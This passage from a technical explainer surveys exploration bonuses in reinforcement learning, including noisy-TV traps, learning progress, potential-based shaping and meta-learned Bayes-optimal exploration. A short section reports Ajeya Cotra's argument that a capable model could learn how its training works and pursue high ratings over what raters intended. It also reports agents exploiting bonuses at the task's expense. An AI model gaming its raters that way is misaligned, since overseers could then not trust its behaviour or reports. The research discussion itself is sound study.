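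A better sensor would make the lift predictable, and a better model might do the same for the digits, so whether an error is irreducible depends on the agent as well as the environment.

In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of noise in one small maze, where the agent saw only the squares around it and had to get past four blocks to reach the markers behind them. When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore, an agent with a modern prediction-error bonus, got little further than the second marker, while an agent with random network distillation still explored the whole maze. Both did worse when random pixels covered a quarter of the views. In the hardest version, the random pixels appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing. BYOL-Explore then kept choosing to do nothing, and the agent with random network distillation also did much worse.

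Random network distillation is meant to avoid rewarding unpredictable outcomes, but its predictor still has to learn from examples, which may take a very long time if the noise never repeats an image. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found that agents using random network distillation could be trapped in versions of Mario and Space Invaders where one action replaced the game screen with a random photograph.

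Count-based bonuses have the same weakness. A television with ten fixed channels soon yields little bonus, because after 1,000 looks the agent has seen each channel about 100 times. But if every image is new, each look earns the full bonus. Mavor-Parker and colleagues cite earlier work in which counting reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds. With images, a pseudo-count could do better than plain counting if its density model treats all screens of static as similar.

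### Rewarding progress

To fix this, Schmidhuber rewarded the agent for the fall in prediction error, known as learning progress. The agent then earns nothing on average from the random pixel, because its best prediction is as wrong after training as before. In the corridor, the error falls from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25 and 0.125, so the agent earns 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and never more than 1 in total. The agent also earns nothing from the digits of π if its network can't learn to predict them.

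Progress is hard to measure from single observations. Suppose training happens to shift the prediction for the random pixel from 0.5 to 0.6. If the pixel then shows 1, the squared error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16, which looks like progress. If it shows 0, the error has risen to 0.36. The average change is close to zero, but the individual rewards fluctuate.

Learning Progress Monitoring, a method from Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, smooths these jumps with a second network. The algorithm updates the forward model at regular intervals. Between updates it stores the model's recent errors, and the second network, the error model, learns to predict them from the observation and the action. After the next update, the bonus is:

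r_intrinsic = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

On a screen of static the two terms are about equal, so the bonus averages zero. Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They also prove that a simpler version, which compares the two models on a single observation, can be negative even when the model has learned something. The proofs assume noise with a bell-shaped distribution of constant width, and they say the method is difficult to analyse without this assumption.

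In a three-room maze with 2,176 positions, an agent rewarded for improving its predictions visited 1,434 positions when there was a wall of flickering pixels, and 1,340 when the idle action brought up a random photograph. In both cases, it visited more positions than agents using any other method tested. Without noise, an agent rewarded for getting far from the states it remembered did slightly better. Rewarding progress also has a weakness, because some things take a lot of practice before predictions improve, and an agent may leave before then.

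### Subtracting the noise

An agent can also estimate how much of its error is noise and subtract that part. Mavor-Parker and colleagues give the forward model two outputs, a prediction of the next observation and an estimate σ̂² of the variance around it. The bonus is:

r_intrinsic = (squared error) − k · σ̂²

For the random pixel, a good variance estimate is 0.25, so the bonus is zero when k is 1. When k is 2, the setting for Mario and Space Invaders, the bonus for watching the pixel would be −0.25 per step. The training objective penalises high variance estimates, which prevents the network from treating everything as noise.

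In grid worlds with four or six rooms, one useless action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. Agents with an ordinary prediction-error bonus visited far fewer states as a result, while agents that subtracted the noise were almost unaffected. Subtracting the noise also beat random network distillation and inverse-model features in noisy versions of Mario and Space Invaders.

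Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found an unintended trap in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through a maze, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and returns. An agent with inverse-model features kept leaving and returning while dropping dynamite, whose explosions were also hard to predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. When the researchers subtracted the noise, the agent covered more of the maze but scored badly.

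This remedy can fail in places where the network has had little training, because its variance estimates there may not reliably separate noise from what it has yet to learn. Exploration matters most in those places. If the network treats something learnable as noise, the agent loses its incentive to investigate.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues illustrate their remedy with a bet on a die. Someone who bets on a 6 and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can conclude afterwards that the die showed a number from 1 to 5. That fully explains the loss to anyone who knows the rules. A bettor who still can't make sense of it has something left to learn about the game.

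One method trains a network to summarise, after every step, the part of the outcome that nobody could have known beforehand, such as the roll of a die. A second network receives this summary together with the earlier state and the action, and tries to reconstruct the outcome. The agent earns a bonus when the reconstruction is poor. If the summary copied the whole outcome, every reconstruction would be perfect and the agent would earn no bonus for exploring. To prevent this, a third network checks whether the summary is related to the state and action, and the method penalises any relation it finds.

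In the maze with the four blocks, the agent with hindsight explored everything under every kind of noise. The researchers also tried Montezuma's Revenge with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose. With only the bonus as reward, BYOL-Explore made no progress, while the version with hindsight explored most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well.

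Their results in Bank Heist are less convincing. They use the score to measure exploration, and Hindsight raised it a great deal, but in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' experiments a high score came from being trapped. The method also requires training three networks at once, and its guarantee assumes that they can represent the environment correctly. The broadest test, on ten Atari games, used one run per game.

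### Disagreement among several models

An agent can also ignore noise by using disagreement between models, which the planning agents of Caron and colleagues used to estimate information gain. In a simple version, the designers train several forward models and set the bonus to the variance of their predictions. Every model eventually predicts 0.5 for the random pixel, so the variance is zero. In an unfamiliar room, the models disagree because they have different starting weights and little data.

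Hou and colleagues compared several bonuses in Mountain Car. In a noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced its position and speed with random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error with inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
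| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Plain prediction error was almost the best bonus without noise but the worst with it. Learning Progress Monitoring's performance fell the least when noise was added. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because its result there has a margin of nearly 15 points either way. Subtracting the noise did much worse than in its inventors' tests, so it may need careful tuning for each environment.

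Disagreement did well in both versions, but it requires several models, which takes a lot of computation. Jarrett and colleagues add that ensembles are hard to train with large networks and that the models often converge on the same outputs too early. The bonus would then disappear while there was still something to learn.

In *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) reward an agent when an observation changes its estimate of the hidden state of its surroundings. In simulated T-shaped mazes, their agents resisted noise that hindered agents with a prediction-error bonus. Mantiuk and colleagues used much the same kind of bonus, but their agent fixated on randomly moving walls, probably because each look changed its estimate of where the walls were without teaching it anything about how they move. Such a bonus should resist noise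 only if the agent's description of its surroundings leaves the noise out.

### Do people watch the television?

People can also get stuck on noise, at least when they are looking for money. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, had 57 people move through a network of images by choosing one of three discs under each image. At one point on the route to the goal, one disc led to a random one of 50 other images. From each of those, one disc led back to the route and the other two led to another random image, so this part of the network worked like a noisy television.

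The participants had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the network was arranged so that they would almost certainly find only one. Those who found the 2-franc goal had a reason to keep looking for a better one, and they did so in the random part, with no sign of giving up over the last four rounds. Those who found the 4-franc goal had no better one to look for and spent less time among the random images, but some still went there. Ignorance of the layout doesn't seem to explain this, because more than half of all participants could draw the whole route afterwards. A model driven by novelty matched their choices better than models driven by surprise or information gain.

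Other experiments suggest that people do track learning progress. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) let people choose freely among learning activities and found evidence that they monitor their own progress, which could keep them from persisting with things they can't learn. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) used sequences that were noisy but learnable. People stayed with a sequence longer when they were learning more from it, but novelty also influenced what they chose next. These findings are compatible with the study of the 50 images, since people may follow progress when they want to learn and novelty when they are searching for something better.

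### An informative action that the best policy skips

The experiments show what some artificial agents did after a certain amount of training. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, ask instead what an agent would do if it earned as much of the bonus as possible. They prove that several well-known bonuses can lead such an agent to skip the most informative action.

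Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. If it plays, it doesn't learn this, but the display stays on and each button press produces a digit that depends on the button and a colour that depends on a coin toss. The agent knows these rules from the start, so it has nothing to learn from the display. In both modes, the agent will hear the alarm if it rings.

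Viteri and colleagues compare the two choices by asking whether the record of one policy could stand in for the record of another. An agent that inspected can perfectly imitate a player's record by tossing its own coins and writing down what the display would have shown. A player can't work out what inspection would have revealed, because however long the alarm has stayed silent, it may still ring later. Inspecting is therefore strictly better as exploration.

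More precisely, a policy explores at least as well as another if, given enough time, we can use its record to imitate any finite record of the other as closely as we like. The imitation has to succeed in every possible world (here, for every possible delay), without our knowing which world is real. The error runs from 0 for a perfect imitation to 1 for a complete mismatch. If a policy inspects with probability s, the error in imitating the inspection is (1 − s)/2. If it never inspects, the error is 1/2, because we can do no better than guess.

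Three familiar kinds of bonus favour playing:

- **Counts.** After inspecting, the agent sees almost nothing but zeros, while a player keeps seeing different digits and colours, which earn more under a simple pseudo-count. If the reward is added up over 64 steps or more, every optimal policy skips the inspection.
- **Surprise.** The colour on the display is a coin toss, so each one earns the player another bit of surprise. Every optimal policy plays, whatever the discount factor.
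- **Empowerment.** A player's choice of button determines the next digit, which is worth one bit of influence whenever the display responds. With the display off, the agent has no influence over what it observes. Again, every optimal policy plays.

Bonuses based on changes in belief do better here. Viteri and colleagues examine four, which measure how much the agent's probabilities for the possible worlds change. All four favour inspecting when the discount factor is below 1. But two of them fail in another example, where the agent can either learn four random bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth.

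One of these two, the absolute reward, adds up how much each probability changes. The four bits have 16 possible combinations, so each starts with a probability of 1/16. Learning all four bits at once raises one probability by 15/16 and lowers the other 15 by 1/16 each, for a total of 1.875. Learning a single bit doubles half of the remaining probabilities and reduces the other half to zero, for a total change of 1 each time. The agent therefore earns 3 for learning three bits one at a time, which is more than it earns for learning all four at once. The other, the Hellinger reward, uses the square roots of the probabilities and fails in the same way. Both measure the size of each change in the agent's beliefs, and several small changes can add up to more than one large change.

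The two that pass this test are information gain and the Brier reward, which adds up the squared changes in the probabilities. Information gain is 4 bits for learning four bits at once and only 3 for learning three in turn. However, both rewards have a problem with the alarm if there is no discounting and the agent runs forever. A player will eventually hear any alarm that rings, and it grows more certain that none will as the silence continues. In the limit, every policy earns 2 bits of information gain, so inspecting and playing are tied.

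This tie requires infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability, every strict improvement in exploration raises the undiscounted totals of information gain and of the Brier reward. The same is true of any reward whose total equals the expected rise in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs, roughly one that is higher when beliefs are more definite.

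They also construct a score that works for any set of worlds by adding up a policy's errors in imitating a long list of other possible records. No algorithm can compute such a score in general. In small planning problems with 22 sets of worlds, a finite version left smaller errors than the Brier reward in 18 cases and larger errors in two. An earlier benchmark, however, had found no advantage.

A bonus rewards something that designers can measure and that usually accompanies learning, such as rare observations, surprise or changing beliefs. An agent can pursue this stand-in without learning anything, as the player of the alarm machine does under the best possible policy and the car in Bank Heist did in a real game. Information gain comes closest to rewarding learning itself, but designers who use large networks usually need a stand-in for it too.

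The alarm result applies only to optimal policies, which training may not find. An agent in training may also inspect the machine many times before it settles on playing, so it could collect evidence that its final policy would skip. The standard of comparison is also strict, because it requires success in every possible world. With the paper's starting probabilities, a player who has heard nothing at ten chances for the alarm to ring can put the probability of a later alarm at about one in a thousand, which is enough certainty for many purposes.

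## Does a bonus used in training become a goal of the trained agent?

Once training has ended, an agent can seek novelty only if it has some way of telling what is new.

Suppose we train two parcel agents in the same building with the same count-based bonus. One chooses its actions from the current view alone. The other has a memory, a part of the network that carries information from step to step, so its choices can also depend on what it saw earlier in the episode (one run of the environment, from start to reset). We then put both in a building they have never visited, with their weights fixed and the bonus switched off.

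The agent without memory may still open doors, because opening doors like these earned a bonus at some point in training. But it can't tell its first visit to a room from its tenth unless an earlier visit left a trace, such as a light left on. If the doors swing shut, it will open the same one whenever it passes. It explores the new building only to the extent that the habits it learned in training happen to work there.

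The agent with memory could skip the rooms it has seen and try the others, but it won't necessarily. If its bonus faded during training, its memory may hold only what deliveries require. A general search strategy is more likely if the designers reset the counts at the start of every episode, because visiting a place for the first time in an episode then keeps earning a bonus. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues warn in *Agent-centric learning* (2025) that objectives such as novelty can still overfit an agent to its training environment. Even an agent that searches every new building efficiently may have learned only how to search, without representing knowledge as worth having.

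### When a bonus changes the best policy

A bonus that never fades can make a different policy optimal. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with an empty room of 15 by 15 squares that contains one coin. Stepping on the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. The policy that maximises points takes the shortest path to the coin. But the bonus is partly episodic, so it returns in every episode, and the policy that maximises points plus bonus avoids the coin. If each new square earned 0.01, for example, an agent could collect a bonus of almost 2 by wandering, and it would give up most of that by going straight to the coin.

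The same thing can happen in a real game. In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on Pong with a single policy and a permanent bonus. It averaged −9.4, while the learner they built it on scored 20.9 without a bonus.

A bonus that fades to zero need not have this effect, but training may still fail to find the best policy for the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, a two-step detour to look into a side room lowers the value of a delivery by only about 2%, so training does little to remove the habit. An agent that still looks into rooms after the bonus is gone may just not have finished learning.

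### Bonuses that cancel out

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of extra reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged however long it lasts. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, state it as:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a step and s′ is the state after it. The potential Φ is a number the designer assigns to each state. For example, Φ could be higher for places closer to the desk.

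To see why this works, we can add up the extra rewards along a path of three steps, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, so after N steps the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the task goes on forever and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

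Suppose Φ is 1 in the side room and 0 in the corridor, and γ is 0.9. The agent earns 0.9 for going in. Coming straight out earns −1, discounted to −0.9 because it comes a step later, so the visit earns nothing overall. If the agent stays, it earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 at every step, and over an endless stay these discounted losses also add up to −0.9. The extra reward can draw an agent into the room early in training, but no policy can gain from it in the long run.

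In a finite episode, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't vanish, so the agent could gain extra reward by finishing in a state with high potential. Designers can prevent this by setting the potential to zero at the last step.

Ordinary novelty bonuses don't have this form. A count-based bonus rewards the agent both for entering the room and for leaving it, with no offsetting penalty. It also depends on the agent's history, so the same step gets different bonuses at different times, whereas Φ in the original theorem depends only on the state.

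Forbes and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the bonus back at the end of the episode. The agent receives its usual bonus at every step except the last, when it loses the discounted total of the bonuses it has collected. The bonuses therefore cancel out over the episode whatever the agent does, but it takes a while to learn this, and in the meantime it explores. However, the large penalty can teach the agent that places it reaches late in an episode are bad, when those may be the places it most needs to explore. A normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus at each step, so that neither the bonuses nor the final correction is biased in one direction.

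They tested this in a small grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of visits to a position in the current episode. With the largest bonus, the normalised agent learned the task in 1.26 million steps and then averaged 51 steps per episode. An agent with the ordinary bonus took 6.07 million steps to learn and then averaged 62. Agents without a bonus, or with the version that isn't normalised, never learned to reach the goal reliably. With the smallest bonus, the agent with the ordinary kind learned fastest, and the agent without a bonus ended up with the shortest episodes, so the correction is most useful when the bonus is large enough to distort the task.

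The proof does not cover bonuses that depend on the agent's future actions, such as empowerment. An extended version, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), gives a more general family of conversions that also preserve the optimal policy.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to taking the bonus back after every episode, because what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next. They let the potential depend on everything the agent has observed during training. For example, it could be the number of different rooms the agent has ever entered, which never falls and can't exceed the number of rooms in the building. They prove that if the potential is bounded and never falls, the best policy for the combined reward eventually comes as close as we like to the best policy for the task. Roughly, this is because the potential must eventually stop rising,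 and after that it gives no policy an advantage over another.

In one experiment, an agent had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When its bonus was based on a potential equal to the number of different levers it had tried, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and then settled on the right one. An agent rewarded for varying its recent choices kept switching between the right lever and the others. In Mountain Car, an agent rewarded for the car's current distance from the bottom of the valley learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using the greatest distance reached so far as the potential helped the agent reach the goal sooner.

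These guarantees are about which policies are optimal, so they don't rule out a learned interest in novelty. If two routes to the desk are equally short and one passes more side rooms, both are optimal, but the bonus may determine which one the agent learns. The guarantees also don't cover what the agent does in a building it wasn't trained in.

### Telling the agent how much novelty counts

Never Give Up was designed to keep exploring throughout training. The episodic part of its bonus shrinks as the agent revisits similar states, then resets when a new episode starts. A second part, based on random network distillation, multiplies the episodic part by up to five for observations that are rare over the whole of training. This multiplier fades as training continues, but the bonus never disappears because the episodic part keeps resetting.

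Badia and colleagues point out that such a bonus is hard to switch off once the policy has learned to follow it. They therefore train one network to follow 32 policies. Each has its own weight β for the bonus, from 0 to 0.3, and the network receives β as an input. At β = 0, the network is trained to maximise only the game's points. It also has a memory and receives the bonus from the previous step, so it can respond to the bonus directly.

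To study exploration by itself, the researchers put an agent with a single exploratory policy in a new random maze in every episode, with no points to earn. The colours of the walls changed at random at every step. The agent learned to follow each branch as far as it could and then backtrack, sometimes for dozens of steps, to reach an unexplored part. This is what we would hope for from the parcel agent with memory. The experiment shows that a policy can learn a way of exploring that works in mazes it hasn't seen. But the bonus was still among the agent's inputs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the agent would explore without it.

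The effect of changing β varied widely between Atari games. In Q\*bert, the agent scored about the same at β = 0.3 as at β = 0, and it seems to have learned to play for points both times. In Pitfall! and Beam Rider, the two settings produced very different behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the exploratory setting (β = 0.3) scored higher, because getting beyond about 16,000 points takes many moves that don't raise the score until much later.

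The results from Pitfall! and Beam Rider are evidence against the idea that training with a bonus gives a network a fixed desire for novelty. With the same weights, the agent can pursue novelty or mostly ignore it, depending on a single input, β. But the designers trained the network to respond to β in this way, so we can't infer from its behaviour at β = 0 how an ordinary agent would behave if its bonus were switched off after training.

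Agent57, the successor to Never Give Up, also chooses β automatically. At the start of each episode, a controller picks one of the 32 policies based on the points they have recently earned. Agent57 uses separate networks to estimate future points and future bonuses, which made it much better at finding the coin when the bonus was large. It was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 Atari games, although it needed 78 billion frames to do so in Skiing.

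In some games, including Gravitar and Beam Rider, the controller began with exploratory policies and later switched to ones that exploit what the agent has learned. In Hero, it generally selected a high β throughout, but exploration persisted there only because it went along with a high score. The system as a whole uses novelty as a means to a high score, even though each exploratory policy is trained to seek it for its own sake.

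### Exploration after the bonus is gone

A more direct way to find out what a bonus leaves behind is to remove it and move the agent somewhere new. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, did this in two phases. In the first, an agent explored several environments with no task and received a bonus of:

r_intrinsic = 1/(N(s′) + N(c))

N(s′) is the number of times the agent has reached the new state, and N(c) is the number of times it has seen the same change in the environment. Picking up a key is a rare change, so it gives a larger bonus than walking around. The counts are reset at random times because otherwise the bonus would shrink to zero and every policy would be equally good.

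In the second phase, Parisi and colleagues froze the exploration policy and put the agent in new environments with tasks. They trained a second policy on the extrinsic reward alone and added the two policies' scores for each action before converting the sums to probabilities. At first the frozen policy mostly decides what the agent does. For example, an agent that has to reach a box behind a locked door starts by picking up the key, because it learned earlier that keys are interesting. As the agent finds rewards, the new policy's scores grow and gradually outweigh those of the frozen policy. The method matched or outperformed earlier ones in several unseen environments.

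The agent kept exploring here without any bonus, but the researchers ensured this by freezing the policy. Its exploration looks more like a retained skill or habit than a wish to know something. Parisi and colleagues wanted their agent to stay attracted to certain objects even after they became familiar, much as people still want to press a doorbell after pressing hundreds. But curiosity about what a doorbell does should end once we know.

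Other transfer experiments leave the same question open. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review, reports that the exploration policy of Pathak and colleagues' curious agent sped up learning on game levels it had not seen. The review also describes a policy by Jayaraman and Grauman that learned to look around a scene to reduce uncertainty about the unseen parts, and that helped with tasks the agent did not know about during training. This policy is closer to information-seeking, since where it looks depends on what is still unknown. But a good method of looking around would help with later tasks whether or not the agent valued the information.

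*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with 20 runs in which agents received an episodic count bonus during training but not during evaluation. The bonus improved transfer to later tasks in only some conditions.

### Being shaped by a reward and seeking it

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that we shouldn't assume a trained agent wants its reward. In the usual training methods, the reward is a number that the algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations led to it. If the parcel agent earns a bonus after opening a door, training strengthens whatever made it open the door, which could be a reflex triggered by door handles or an interest in what is behind the door. The agent doesn't need to know that the bonus exists for this to happen.

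An experiment by Lidayan and colleagues fits this argument. They used meta-reinforcement learning to train a network with memory on many small gambling problems. In each problem, the network had ten pulls on two slot machines, one that paid out 10% of the time and one that paid out 90% of the time. The researchers added a training reward for pulling whichever machine had paid out first. The network could see its winnings but never this extra reward. It still learned to stay with the first machine that paid out, even when it was the one that paid out 10% of the time. The extra reward changed what the network did without being something it could observe and pursue. When the researchers used the same quantity as a potential, the network learned faster and still ended up with the best strategy.

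Others expect capable agents to pursue reward. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a powerful model trained on human ratings of many tasks could learn how its training works, and that using this knowledge to get high ratings would earn more reward than doing what the raters intended. The disagreement is partly about whether an agent earns noticeably more by aiming at the reward than by aiming at things that usually accompany it. For a novelty bonus in an ordinary building, the difference is probably small, since going into unvisited rooms already earns most of the available bonus. A noisy television makes the difference large, but an agent that learns to watch it may only have acquired a habit of watching, rather than the goal of getting the bonus.

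Turner's argument is also weaker for some designs. If a program simulates the results of its possible actions and picks the action with the highest predicted bonus, it pursues the bonus by construction. Never Give Up is an intermediate case. Its network receives the last bonus as an input and could learn to act in ways that raise it, but it could also use the number only as a sign of whether it has been somewhere before.

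None of these experiments directly tests whether a bonus has become a goal. They measure scores, places visited or the speed of later learning, and an agent with a good search routine could do well on all of these without valuing knowledge. Evidence from inside the network would help, but researchers who compare bonuses often don't look for it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) compares agents with five kinds of memory and an agent with no memory, each trained with and without episodic bonuses, and explicitly leaves open whether a bonus changes what the network encodes.

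## Why would an agent rewarded only for its task seek information?

An agent can have good reason to seek information even if its designers never reward it for doing so, because what it learns on one turn can help it get more reward on later ones. Suppose an agent chooses between two options on every turn. The known option always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown option has a 30% chance of giving 1 every time and a 70% chance of giving 0 every time. The agent can find out which by trying it once.

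If the agent considers only the current turn, it should never try the unknown option, which pays 0.3 on average. Over H turns, sticking with the known option earns 0.5H. An agent that tries the unknown option first and then keeps whichever is better earns 0.3 on average on the first turn. On each later turn it earns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.5 with probability 0.7, an average of 0.65. Its expected total is:

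0.3 + 0.65(H − 1) = 0.65H − 0.35

| Turns (H) | Always take the known option | Try the unknown option, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.15 |

Trying the unknown option lowers expected reward by 0.2 on the first turn and raises it by 0.15 on every later turn, so it is worthwhile if the agent has at least three turns. The gain of 0.15 per turn is the value of information, the expected improvement in later reward from choosing with the information rather than without it. If the good version of the unknown option gave a reward of only 0.4, the agent would go back to the known option whatever it found. The information would then be worth nothing, and the agent shouldn't give up any reward to get it, even with a million turns left.

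Discounting has much the same effect as a deadline. If the task never ends, trying the unknown option is worthwhile only when the discount factor is above 4/7 (about 0.57).

An agent that reasons this way has only instrumental curiosity, whether it looks eager to learn, as when H is 10, or completely incurious, as when H is 2.

### Beliefs as part of the state

This extends to other problems if we include the agent's beliefs in the state. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can keep a probability for each possibility and update these probabilities after every observation. In the resulting Bayes-adaptive decision process, an action changes what the agent believes as well as where it is. Both affect the reward it can expect from then on, so a single calculation of expected reward accounts for both exploring and exploiting.

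In the example, let b be the probability that the unknown option is good and h the number of turns left. The highest total the agent can expect is:

V(b, h) = max{0.5 + V(b, h − 1), b[1 + V(1, h − 1)] + (1 − b)V(0, h − 1)}

The first entry in the brackets is for the known option, which leaves b unchanged, and the second is for the unknown option, which changes b to 1 or 0. We solve this by working back from the last turn. With one turn left, V(0.3, 1) is the larger of 0.5 and 0.3. With two left, the value is the larger of 1.0 and 0.95. With three left, it is the larger of 1.5 and 1.6, so trying the unknown option first is now better. The formula contains no reward for changing b, so the change helps only by leading to better choices later.

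One try usually reveals much less than this. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) uses two-armed bandits, problems in which an agent must learn the payoffs of two levers by pulling them. In one version, each lever pays 1 with a fixed but hidden probability, and at the start every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Two numbers then describe the agent's belief about a lever: α, which is one plus the number of times it has paid, and β, which is one plus the number of times it hasn't. The estimated chance that the next pull pays is α/(α + β).

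Suppose an agent has never pulled lever A, while lever B has paid 9 times out of 18. The estimate for both is 0.5. With one pull left, the agent has no reason to prefer either. With two pulls left, it should start with A. If A pays, the estimate for A rises to 2/3 and the agent pulls it again. If A doesn't pay, the agent switches to B, which is still at 0.5. The expected total is 0.5 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/2), or about 1.08. If the agent starts with B, one more result barely changes B's estimate, and the expected total is about 1.01. The best policy is therefore to start with the lever the agent knows less about, as if the agent received a bonus for novelty.

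With many pulls left, this calculation becomes impractical because the number of possible records grows so quickly. John Gittins published a shortcut for bandits in 1979. Each lever gets an index that depends only on its own record, and the agent pulls the lever with the highest index. The index is the fixed payment per turn that would make the agent indifferent between trying the lever and taking the payment. For the unknown option in the first example, in an endless task, the index is 0.3/(1 − 0.7γ), or about 0.90 with a discount factor γ of 0.95. The unknown option pays only 0.3 on average, but it is worth trying unless the known option pays more than about 0.90.

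Most tasks have no such shortcut. An agent in an unfamiliar building can't list every possible floor plan and work out what it would learn by opening each door.

### Training a network to explore

A network can learn the results of this calculation without carrying it out. In meta-reinforcement learning, designers train one network, which has a memory, on many related tasks. For each episode, they draw a new task at random without telling the network which one. The network receives its last action and last reward as inputs. Its weights stay the same during the episode, so it has to keep whatever it learns about the current task in its memory. Between episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward per episode.

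Suppose we train a network in this way on the first example, with ten turns per episode and a good unknown option in 30% of episodes. A network that always takes the known option averages 5 per episode. One that tries the unknown option first and keeps taking it only if it is good averages 6.15, so training favours it. Its memory only has to record whether it has tried the option and, if so, whether the option was good. A network with no memory can't act on what it found, so it does best by never trying the unknown option.

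After training, the network can explore a new task with no bonus and no further changes to its weights. In a 2019 paper, Pedro Ortega and colleagues argued that if such training goes far enough, the network will follow the Bayes-optimal policy, which the full calculation with beliefs would choose. Roughly, this is because the average return over many randomly drawn tasks estimates the quantity that the Bayesian calculation maximises.

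Mikulik and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks for which they could compute the best policy exactly. Ten were prediction tasks, such as estimating the odds of a biased coin, and four were two-armed bandits. On the bandits, they trained networks for 100 million steps in episodes of 20 pulls. They compared the rewards of ten separately trained networks with those of the optimal agent, which used Gittins indices. The networks' behaviour was "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal agent's, and in the episodes they show, it stayed that way for 30 pulls, 10 more than in training. Networks with different starting weights behaved differently early in training but converged on the same behaviour.

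The researchers also compared the trained network's memory, which holds 512 numbers, with the state of the optimal agent, which stores α and β for each lever. They trained a second network to translate the memory into the optimal agent's state, and the optimal agent did almost as well when it acted on the translated state. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because the trained network stores details it doesn't need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts for a biased coin, so they leave the optimal agent in the same state, but they may leave the network in different states.

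In the bandit tasks, the researchers could often translate the memory of an *untrained* network about as accurately as that of a trained one. They suspect that a large random network keeps a different trace of every history, so a translator can recover the counts from it. Finding the counts in a network's memory therefore doesn't show that the network uses them. The match between choices after translation is better evidence.

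This also limits how much terminal curiosity the trained networks could have. If they valued information enough to give up reward for it, they would have earned less than the optimal agent. But the comparison was between total rewards, so a preference for information would not have shown up if it didn't reduce reward, such as a preference for the more informative of two equally good levers.

Besides the task's reward, the training objective included a small term, with a weight of 0.003, that favours randomness in the choice of actions. This term rewards random pulls whether or not the agent learns from them, so it doesn't explain why the networks explored when they were uncertain and then stopped.

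### When exploring stops paying

If exploration is only a means to reward, it should disappear when it no longer increases reward. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) tested this with another two-armed bandit. One lever always gives a reward of 0. The other gives an average reward μ, which is drawn for each episode from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. Individual rewards vary around μ with standard deviation σ_l. The agent has T pulls, which the paper calls its lifetime.

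If the agent spends n pulls on the uncertain lever before deciding, its expected total is:

−n + E[(T − n) · μ · p(μ̂ > 0)]

Each of the n pulls reduces the agent's reward by 1 on average. The agent then estimates μ as μ̂, and p(μ̂ > 0) is the probability that it decides to use the lever for the rest of its lifetime.

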